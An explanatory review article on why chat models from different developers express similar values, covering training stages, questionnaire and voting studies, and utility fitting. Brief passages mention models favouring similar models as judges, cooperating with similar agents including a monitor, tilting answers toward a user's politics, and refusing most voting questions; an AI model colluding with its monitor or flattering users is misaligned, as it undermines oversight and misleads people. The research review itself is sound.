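# Why chat models from different developers express similar values: shared post-training or shared base models

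## What it means for two models to share values, and what could cause it

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer users as an assistant. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, as well as the chat models in Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, which anyone can download. Different companies build chat models from different base models. A base model is the result of the first and largest phase of training, before the model learns to act as an assistant. Yet chat models from different companies often give similar answers to questions that facts can't settle, such as how to weigh honesty against kindness or whether a country should admit more immigrants. One possible cause is the later phase, post-training, in which companies use similar data and methods and sometimes train on the answers of one another's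 models. Another is that the base models all learned from large and overlapping collections of web text.

How much models agree, and why, matters outside the field too. Developers now use models to grade and supervise other models, which is much less useful if both have the same blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A user who asks two assistants for advice may also overestimate how independent the second answer is. Economists have a related worry about "monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate for each decision-maker alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture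 and its Critics* (2026) doubts some of the usual objections but finds the loss of information more compelling, though it adds that one system built from many different algorithms can avoid this loss. Separately built AI systems might also coordinate easily without communicating, since, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out, a common cause is enough to correlate two decisions. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found that most of the nine models they tested cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma after reading that the other player was similar. Such cooperation may be welcome between two trading agents, but it is unwelcome between a model and its monitor.

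### How a chat model is made, and where opinions get in

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains a network to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush and then moves on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

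Opinions can enter at this first stage because people wrote the text, and whoever filters the collection decides which of those opinions stay in. Openly political writing is a small share of the collection, but in several terabytes of text that is still a large amount. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classed about 5 percent of the documents it sampled from pretraining collections as leaning left or right, and about half that share in the datasets for later stages.

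Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects instructions with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the data is different, and the model learns only from the answers, not from the users' questions. So when the examples involve values, the model learns to imitate the values expressed by whoever wrote the answers. In InstructGPT, OpenAI's influential recipe from 2022, people wrote most of the roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 uses about a million examples, which Lambert describes as primarily synthetic, meaning that language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, wrote most of them.

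The next stage is preference optimization. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model to score answers. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

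Opinions have more ways to enter a model during preference training than at any other stage. Raters have their own tastes, and the guidelines they follow can carry the opinions of whoever wrote them. The rater is often a language model because human ratings are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more and one by a leading model at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has the reverse, and a consistent bias could pull many models in the same direction. Developers also describe the behavior they want in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, though Lambert notes that outsiders don't know how hard a company works to make its models follow them. The reward model is also usually a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases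 from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that it keeps some leanings from its pretraining.

A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the rater with a check on whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. It has grown quickly since late 2024, but opinions have little direct effect on these checks. Ceron and colleagues left this stage out of their analysis of the open model Olmo 3 because the data used in this stage is mainly mathematics and code.

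Researchers disagree about how much post-training can change a model. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that later stages mostly select a format for talking to users. If something similar held for values, post-training would select among values the base model could already express. Lambert accepts a milder version of the hypothesis for light post-training only, and otherwise thinks it is wrong, because base models that learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning then score higher on a wide range of tests. But this evidence is about abilities, and a model could need heavy training to become good at mathematics but very little to change its answer on immigration.

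### Expressed values and three kinds of agreement

"Expressed values" here means the positions and priorities that show in a model's answers. Researchers can study these without deciding whether the model really holds values. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) count as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. They judge this from the responses and make no claim about the model's inner workings. For example, if a user complains that a job does not fit, an assistant that suggests reshaping the role expresses a regard for personal agency, and one that suggests using the time to learn new skills expresses a regard for professional growth. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) refer to latent values underneath the answers, but they measure the stance (support, neutral or oppose) that a model's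 answers take on a topic.

Two models can agree in these values in several ways, and the loosest is to have the same average position. For example, on four policy questions that each have a left-wing and a right-wing answer, model A might give the left-wing answer to the first three and model B to the last three. Both give left-wing answers 75 percent of the time, so a chart of political leanings would put them at the same spot. But they give the same answer to only two of the four questions, as often as we would expect if each model chose its answers by coin flip.

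A value profile lists a model's scores on a set of values or topics, so it can distinguish two models that have the same overall lean. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, represent a model's value on a topic as the average probabilities that its answers support, stay neutral or oppose, taken over all their prompts on that topic. A profile like this still averages within each topic, so two models that each support immigration in 60 percent of their answers may do so in response to different prompts.

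The strictest kind is agreement item by item: the same answer to the same question. Here one has to ask how often two models would coincide by chance, and the figure is higher than most people would guess. Goel and colleagues work this out for tests that have right answers. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with errors that have nothing to do with each other, will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match in correctness on 82 percent. The usual correction, which Goel and colleagues take from research on image classifiers, is to measure the excess over chance as a share of the excess that was possible:

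$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of matches and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the rate expected by chance. If the two models in fact match on 91 percent of questions, then $k = (0.91 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.5$. A match rate that sounds overwhelming turns out to be halfway between independence and identity.

Models can also agree by chance on value questions, which have no answer key. If two models each answer yes to 80 percent of a questionnaire, independently of one another, they will agree on 68 percent of it (64 percent both yes, 4 percent both no). Correcting for chance agreement is not enough when nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question. Nearly every person and every chat model will say that torturing animals for fun is wrong, so there is little reason to search the training data for a special cause when two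 models agree on it. The comparison needs a baseline for the similarity to expect anyway from the wording of the question or the way people answer it.

Item-by-item comparison can also exaggerate differences. If one model puts 51 percent on yes and another puts 49 percent, they have opposite top answers even though they give almost the same probabilities. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities that models give to each option, where these are available, rather than only the top answers.

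### Why a raw correlation misleads

The obvious way to compare two value profiles is to correlate them. The fictional example below shows two models' ratings of four values on a scale from 0 to 6, along with each value's average rating across a large group of models.

| Value | Model A | Model B | Average of all models | A minus average | B minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
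| Kindness | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Tradition | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Obedience | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The two profiles correlate at 0.98, but any two models in this imaginary population would correlate at about that level, because all of them rank honesty highest and obedience lowest. The centred correlation is the correlation that remains after subtracting the average profile from each model's profile. Here it is exactly −1, because wherever model A is above the average, model B is below it by the same amount.

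Psychologists faced this problem in comparing people long before chatbots were surveyed. The personality study *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* separates a profile's normativeness, meaning how closely it follows the group's average, from its distinctiveness, meaning how far it lies above or below the average on each trait. Romantic partners can look well matched merely because both have profiles close to the average. In *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) report that raw correlations between partners' emotion ratings were high for every couple at every moment, since nearly everybody reports more happiness than anger. They advise researchers to centre the ratings whenever all the profiles share a pattern like this.

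Centring can also mislead. The average has to come from many models, because subtracting the average of just two profiles always leaves exactly opposite deviations, whatever the profiles were. A weaker form of this effect persists in larger groups, since the deviations on each value must sum to zero. Among $n$ models with deviations of similar size, the centred correlation therefore averages about $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.11 for ten models, so the neutral point in a small sample is below zero. The centred correlation also doesn't show how large the differences are. Models A and B never differ by more than 0.4 points in the table, so it would be wrong to say that they have opposite values. They agree on nearly everything, and the small deviations that point in opposite directions might be no more than noise from one run to the next. A correlation of either sort also ignores the general level of the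 scores. The profiles (6, 5, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 1, 0) correlate perfectly although they are two points apart on every value.

Centring also removes whatever all the models have in common, which matters more for the question of causes. It can show that two models are closer to each other than to the rest, but not why the whole group puts honesty first, because subtracting the average removes that shared priority. A raw correlation keeps it but mixes it with everything else. Anyone explaining the agreement among chat models needs both figures and has to be clear about which one a given theory is meant to explain.

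### What "shared base" can mean

The rival explanation is that models agree because they share a base, and "shared base" has at least three senses. In the narrowest, two chat models start from the same checkpoint, or saved set of network weights, which makes them siblings. Tülu 3, for example, is a sibling of the chat model Meta made from the same Llama 3.1 base. Brand names are a poor guide to which models share a base. Lambert mentions that Cursor, a programming tools company, built its Composer 2.5 by fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, which comes from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

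In a wider sense, two models share a base if their pretraining text overlaps. Ceron and colleagues went through the documentation of several open models and found that Olmo 3 has seven datasets in common with SmolLM3, another seven with Marin-8B, two large ones with Apertus-8B, and none with Falcon 2 or Pythia. Models with no dataset in common may still have overlapping text, since two separate crawls of the web can pick up the same pages, and can certainly pick up the same sort of writer. For most commercial models, outsiders cannot list the shared datasets.

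The third sense is having the same developer. Gemma 2, for instance, comes in several sizes, each with its own weights, but all made by one company with the same data filters, raters and rules about sensitive subjects. If models from one developer resemble each other, the cause could be their pretraining or their post-training, and the resemblance alone does not favour either explanation.

Models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, have no checkpoint in common, so shared weights cannot explain why chat models built on them agree. The base explanation therefore contains two claims. The sibling claim is that two models from one base resemble each other more than two models that share only their post-training data. The cross-family claim is that models from different families agree because their pretraining text overlaps.

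Base models could give the models built on them shared traits without being the source of the values common to all chat models, which might come from post-training. Or post-training might remove the traits specific to each base but leave a leaning that all web text imparts. It is easy to mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for the other. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scores "Love" highest as the greatest thing ever, while the one built on Llama scores "Freedom" highest. This is good evidence that bases matter, but it shows them making two models differ and doesn't explain why Llama and Gemma models would agree.

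Researchers can test the sibling claim directly by cross-tuning, which means training each of several base models on each of several post-training datasets. Two bases and two datasets produce four models, and researchers can compare the pairs that share a base with the pairs that share a dataset. The cross-family claim is much harder to test this way because it would require several pretraining runs on deliberately different text, and pretraining is more expensive than post-training.

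### Four candidate causes

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that decision-makers that share components, such as training data or a model, will produce more uniform outcomes. For chat models, the open question is which of four candidate components causes them to express similar values.

The first is shared post-training data and practice. Developers of open models have relied on a few public datasets, such as UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset that Lambert says was arguably still the best of its kind for open recipes a year after its breakthrough. The leading companies keep their human preference data private as a competitive advantage, so their data and practice can only be similar, with raters given similar instructions and developers holding similar ideas of what a helpful and harmless assistant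 sounds like. Lambert also reports that recipes have become more varied as the field has matured, which is weak evidence against this cause. If this is the main cause, different base models should become more similar in their values after the same post-training, and models built from the same base should diverge after different post-training.

Models may also have learned from one another's outputs. Distillation trains a student model on the answers of a stronger teacher, and Lambert calls it common practice to distil closed commercial models into smaller open ones. This overlaps with the first cause but differs from it, because one model can write the datasets of two developers without any example appearing in both. Models can also learn from chatbot outputs during pretraining, as text from chatbots spreads across the web. If models came to share values in this way, students should resemble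 their teachers more than they resemble other models of their own size and date.

Overlapping pretraining text is the third possible cause, and the cross-family claim depends on it. It implies that base models from different families already have similar leanings before developers train them to be assistants. This is hard to check because base models are bad at answering questionnaires. Ceron and colleagues found a rather weak political signal in base models, even with prompts that the models could continue as text.

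Finally, models may agree because there is a human consensus that any well-trained model would reproduce, whichever company built it. Most people think that promises count for something and that cruelty is bad, for example. On this account, models should agree most where people agree and differ where people are divided, so close agreement on questions that split the public would need another explanation. Consensus is hard to separate from the third cause because models learn what people think from text. In principle, changing the corpus would remove a slant peculiar to people who write on the web but leave a true consensus intact. Ceron and colleagues chose three open models because their corpora do not overlap, yet the models still lean broadly the same way, and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all of the corpora. A slant common to people who write on the web would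 predict that imbalance, while a consensus among people in general does not obviously do so.

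## Questionnaires: how far chat models agree on values and politics

Many researchers have compared chat models by giving them surveys written for people. These surveys have a scoring scheme and often include answers from thousands of human respondents for comparison. Models from different companies score almost identically on broad values such as benevolence or tradition. Their political answers are also similar, usually somewhat left of centre, but they differ more on questions about particular laws or politicians.

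### Ten models and 3,000 dilemmas

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure for agreement. The study tested five American and five Chinese models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. In the PVQ-40, a standard questionnaire for these values, respondents read forty short portraits of people and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. Huang and colleagues subtracted each respondent's average rating from their individual ratings, so that a model that rates everything highly does not appear to hold every value strongly.

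The models ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest and gave little weight to power, achievement and tradition. Most pairs of models correlated above 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, and its correlation with the others averaged 0.70.

For a second test, the researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, spread evenly over work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one per value, and the researchers divided the twenty actions into five questions with four options each. In one request, a separated parent complains that the father is taking their three-year-old son to his new partner's house without asking. The options are to insist on being consulted in future, to propose a meeting about what the parents had agreed, to focus on how much the boy will enjoy a bouncy castle,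 or to remind the father of the family's traditions. A model's score on a value is the share of questions in which it picked that value's option, minus the 10 percent expected by chance. These scores correlated at 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair of the ten models.

### How much of the match is specific to AI

Huang and colleagues also gave both tests to people born and living in the United States, and kept the answers of 47 who had paid attention. Individuals differed widely, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. But their average answers correlated with the average of the ten models at 0.99 on the dilemmas and 0.91 on the questionnaire. The priorities that the ten companies' models share are therefore also, on average, those of a small group of Americans, so explaining why the models rank benevolence above power doesn't require a theory of AI training.

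How the options were written may explain much of the match. Most people would probably say that proposing a meeting is better advice than pulling rank over a child's weekend. If the benevolent option is usually sensible and the power option usually obnoxious, anyone who picks sensible advice will get a profile high in benevolence and low in power. Two of the tested models wrote all the options. The researchers checked four models and found no systematic preference for either writer's options, but that check cannot show whether both writers made the same values sound attractive.

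This would also help to explain why the two tests agree so poorly. Questionnaire scores correlated with dilemma scores at only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Huang and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap, in which both groups endorse values that they then fail to act on. The tests may instead measure different things, with one of them partly a test of good advice. Either way, two models' agreement on the PVQ-40 is weak evidence that they would advise a user in the same way.

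The correlation of 0.99 is also weaker evidence of agreement on individual questions than it may seem. Each profile consists of ten averages over 15,000 questions, so models with similar profiles can still answer many questions differently. And because the correlation is raw rather than centred, it doesn't show whether some models are closer to each other than to the rest.

People vary in the values they pick and the models hardly do, but the comparison exaggerates this contrast because each person answered far fewer questions. Each person answered about 107 dilemmas, in which any one value was on offer about 43 times. The researchers calculate that this leaves an error of up to 15 percentage points in how often a person picks a value when it is available. The same formula gives about 1.3 points for a model that answered all 15,000 questions. Some of the human variety is therefore noise,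 and when people met the same dilemma twice in one session, they repeated their answer only 69 percent of the time. People surely differ more than these models, but a fair test would give both the same number of questions.

The models ranked the values in the same order as people did, but their scores were more extreme. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found a large gap between models and people. The study queried each of 106 models 150,000 times, converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values, and compared them with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. Most models were farther from their nearest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other.

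Zhang and colleagues conclude that training condenses human values into a narrow core, partly because the answers of 11 of 21 representative models vary less than those of people within any country. This compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of a whole population, and one person's repeated answers would presumably vary less than a country's too. The two studies also differ on which values the core contains. Zhang and colleagues rank stimulation first for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, while most models in the PVQ-40 study showed little preference for it.

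Questions on which people have no settled view would be a better test of whether models share values that don't just reflect human consensus. In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models about the long-term future and the strategy of AI companies. Models from different developers gave surprisingly similar answers, and they seemed relatively comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, which seems unlikely to reflect a human consensus. But Gundlach describes the work as exploratory, and the evaluation took about two weeks and cost less than $20.

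### Left of centre on political questionnaires

By 2024, David Rozado had given political orientation tests to 24 chat models and found that they generally leaned left. Other researchers have since found the same in many countries. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes a Danish test from February and March 2026, in which Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen lines the statements that candidates respond to before elections. All the models scored at the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

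*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) measured how tight this cluster is using Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Its 2023 questionnaire has 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and respondents answer "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no". Barmettler used 67 of them to compare the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament.

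Barmettler used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of answers varies most, to place Chinese models, Western models and Swiss politicians on one map. Barmettler built the map from the politicians' answers alone, then used each model's 67 answers to place it there. The main direction matched the familiar order of the parties from left to right, and the first two directions together accounted for two thirds of the variation among politicians. All 66 models fell into a small region left of the parliament's midpoint, nearest to the Green Liberals and the centrist party Die Mitte. In four of the six parties, the members were more spread out from left to right than the models were. Chinese and Western models did not differ measurably in position, and neither did open and closed ones.

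The best models of 19 families had an average agreement of 92.3 percent with one another. Barmettler's score squares the difference between two answers, so a "yes" and a "rather yes" count as 94 percent agreement, and a "rather yes" and a "rather no" as 75 percent. The average is therefore not the share of identical answers. Politicians within one party agree at 88.6 percent on the same scale, so separately built models are slightly more alike than party colleagues, at least on Swiss policy questions in German.

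Barmettler takes the match between Chinese and Western models as evidence that pretraining data did not cause it, and suspects preference training instead. This inference is weak because Chinese and Western developers can pretrain on much of the same web text, especially in German, which could explain the match just as well.

### The same models on real votes

Swiss citizens vote on national proposals several times a year, and the government sends each voter a booklet explaining them. Barmettler gave nine flagship models the booklets' short summaries of 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026 and told them to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, which left eight models. This time, Barmettler compared the answers with the parties' official voting recommendations.

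For each model, Barmettler correlated the parties' left-to-right positions with the model's agreement with them, so a negative correlation means more agreement with the left. The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, where five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte. From Smartvote to the referendums, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, while agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by 6. None of the eight referendum correlations is statistically significant alone, so the evidence that the left-wing pattern disappeared is stronger than the evidence that a right-wing one replaced it. A model's position on the Smartvote map also did not predict which way it leaned in the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

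Some pairs of models agreed closely and others did not. GPT-5.4 voted yes on 23 of the 48 proposals and Grok 4.20 on 3. Even if GPT-5.4 supported all three that Grok did, the two disagreed on at least 20 proposals, so they agreed on at most 58 percent. Two models voting independently at those rates would agree on about 52 percent. By contrast, GPT-5.4 matched the actual result of 47 votes and the next best model matched 46, so those two agreed on at least 45. They may have partly remembered the results from training. Barmettler calls this the most serious confound for that comparison, although models did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release.

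The change may come from a tendency to reject proposals of any kind. Grok rarely voted yes, and both it and Mistral Large rejected most progressive proposals and most conservative ones at similar rates, which looks more like a tendency to reject change than a political position. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most bills will usually disagree with the left, even if it agrees with progressive principles in the abstract. The switch from four answer options to two may also have lowered agreement in general, but Barmettler argues that it can't reverse the direction of the pattern.

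*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) had models vote for or against almost 16,000 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with far-right parties. Most models were less willing to support the same motion when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party.

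So asking models to make concrete decisions is not enough to make their answers centrist. The models in this study were older and mostly small, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may account for some of the difference. Many motions only ask a government to act or express a view, so supporting one is a smaller commitment than supporting a law. A habit of answering "for" would also make a model resemble whichever parties support the most motions, the reverse of the problem with Grok.

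Instead of asking models to vote, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had six models write texts such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts on 107 Swedish political issues, about 148,000 texts in all. Karlgren (2026) reports in *Forskare: Därför är AI-chattbottarna centerpartister* that the team compared the stance of each text with the parties' positions and found that five models, including DeepSeek and Mistral, usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception here too. A model that writes balanced texts may well land in the middle without favouring centrist policies, so it could still score left of centre on a questionnaire that doesn't allow balanced answers.

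A model's own position also doesn't predict which parties it recommends to others. When the Danish team asked chatbots to advise invented voters, they too often recommended the Red–Green Alliance (far left), the Moderates (centre) and the Liberal Alliance (right). In Germany, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) found that a language model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard method of matching voters to parties did. The model hardly ever recommended Die Linke, the main party of the far left.

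### Wording, language and refusals

Questionnaires force a model to choose an answer. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites work by Paul Röttger and colleagues, who found that forced answers can differ from free ones and can change with small variations of the prompt. Other evidence is more reassuring for comparisons between models. Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which which model was answering explained over 90 percent of the variation in political scores, and phrasing explained under 2 percent. Huang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt moved PVQ-40 scores by about 9 percent on average and dilemma scores by 2.5 percent.

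Stable answers can still mislead if the format pushes every model in the same direction. If all models tend to pick the first option, or the one that sounds kindest, they would agree under every rewording, partly because of the format. Tests that reword the questions but keep them multiple choice cannot detect this.

A questionnaire also records only how a model answers a user whose views it doesn't know. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports on a Brazilian study in which all 21 models shifted their stance towards the user's own bias. Two models that agree on a questionnaire may therefore give quite different answers to two users who have revealed their politics.

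The language of the question affects some models' answers much more than others'. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 percent of the Swiss referendum proposals, while Mistral Large did so on 50 percent. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65 percent of the proposals in German and 94 percent in Italian. Han and Liu's *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models* put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and two forms of written Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model.

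That seems to conflict with the PVQ-40 study, in which every model's English and Chinese profiles correlated at 0.95 or more. But a raw correlation over ten broad values can stay high even when answers to particular questions change, and the World Values Survey covers many more subjects than Schwartz's portraits do. Huang and colleagues also ran the dilemmas only in English, so there is no Chinese figure to compare with their 0.99.

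Refusals cause a different problem, because the models that refuse most are left out of the results. Barmettler excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 84 percent of the Smartvote questions, and three other models that refused often. Where the remaining models gave no usable answer, Barmettler filled in the neutral midpoint. This could make them look more alike, but the cluster remained when other values replaced the midpoint. A model's refusal rate can also depend on the text it is given. Gemini refused 98 percent of the referendum questions when given the short German summary and 13 percent when given the full German text.

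### Models that take after their makers

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues avoided questionnaires for reasons like these in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), since published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. They emphasize differences between models, whereas the surveys emphasize agreement. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, with plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model read the description and rated, on a five-point scale, what its writer probably thought of the person. They had labelled the figures using a set of 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or for worker rights, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

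Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The contrast was clearest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American group rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher, while the Chinese group mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

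This contrast combines the effect of the developer with that of the language. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models give more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Even the averages by region do not fully separate the two effects, because Buyl and colleagues queried each model only in the languages it supports. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some differences could come from the ratings rather than the descriptions. Comparisons within one country and language isolate the developer's effect better. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures with progressive tags. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to figures concerned with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to those who supported centralized planning.

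Buyl and colleagues and the survey studies can both be right, because they keep different parts of the data. For example, an American and a Chinese model might each rate 1,000 figures from 0 to 1. Both would give a peacemaker 0.9 and a dictator 0.1, and they would match on nearly everyone else, but the American model would give twenty Chinese dissidents 0.7 and the Chinese model would give them 0.4. The correlation over all 1,000 figures would be close to 1. Centring the scores, by subtracting the two models' average for each figure, would remove almost everything except the disagreement over the dissidents. Buyl and colleagues centre the scores for each tag when they compare regions, so their charts show which regions' models are more favourable and leave out the ranking the models share.

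The direction of the differences does not show how large they are. Tijl De Bie, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", though they could matter given how widely people use these models.

The results depend on the subject of the questions as much as on the arithmetic. Barmettler tested the claim that models reflect their creators and found no difference between Chinese and Western models, but the questions were in German and about Swiss policy. A Chinese developer has obvious reasons to steer what a model says about Hong Kong but little reason to steer its views on the Swiss minimum wage. Barmettler's map also shows only the directions in which Swiss politicians differ, so a disagreement about the Chinese government would barely show on it.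 The null result is good evidence that the models share a lean on ordinary domestic policy, but it doesn't contradict the findings about dissidents and heads of state.

Newer tests also find differences over particular people and countries. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* makes 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, choose between two people, companies or countries at a time, over thousands of pairs, and reports clear differences in whom the models favour and trust. Differences between models need not match their countries of origin. The Smith School of Business' *The culture clash with AI bots* describes a study of chatbots as they were in February 2025, in which the French Mistral, the American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek all stressed following rules, while others put more weight on self-direction.

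Models' political leanings also change from one version to the next. Gemini was among the most progressive models in Buyl and colleagues' 2024 data. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, whereas Gemini offered perspectives from both sides.

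## Hard choices: where models from different developers part ways

On a questionnaire, a model can endorse honesty, safety and fairness all at once, and almost any assistant will. The near-perfect correlations on advice dilemmas may come partly from some options sounding more sensible than others. Differences between models are easier to see when both options are reasonable and the model has to give up one value to serve another.

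### Endorsing values and ranking them

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) put this dilemma to 23 models in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*. A journalist asks an assistant to help check a claim that a drug company hid data on side effects. Some internal memos support the claim, but they could also reflect routine dealings with regulators. Millions of people take the drug, and a scare could lead them to stop. The assistant can put safety first by stressing the ambiguity, warning about the risk to patients and recommending that the journalist ask independent pharmacologists before publishing, or it can put honesty first by laying out all the evidence and letting the journalist judge.

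Suppose model A rates honesty 5.5 out of 6 and safety 5.4, while model B rates honesty 5.4 and safety 5.5. Both rate helpfulness 5, autonomy 4.5 and equity 4. Their profiles correlate at 0.99, so the two models appear to have the same values. But if each model always acts on the value it rates higher, they will give opposite answers to the journalist and to any other request that sets honesty against safety. They will agree when the conflict is between any of the other nine pairs of values.

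Two models can endorse the same values and still rank them differently. But here a gap of only a tenth of a point produces the opposite answers. The real models split almost evenly on the journalist's request, with 48 percent of their consistent choices favoring honesty.

### Utility Engineering: fitting one ranking to thousands of choices

The best-known attempt to recover a model's whole ranking is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the pairs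 likely to be most informative.

They then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would reproduce these choices. In the model they used, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The gap between two outcomes, relative to that inconsistency, is

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}$$

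The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If $x$ has an average utility of 1.5, $y$ has 0.5, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 percent of the time. These scores fit well only if the model's choices are coherent. If a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, no ranking fits all three choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed such a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better for larger models.

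Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's list of 500 utilities with the others' by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They ordered the models by score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that higher-scoring models had more similar utilities, including across model families. They call this utility convergence and suggest that pretraining on overlapping data causes it.

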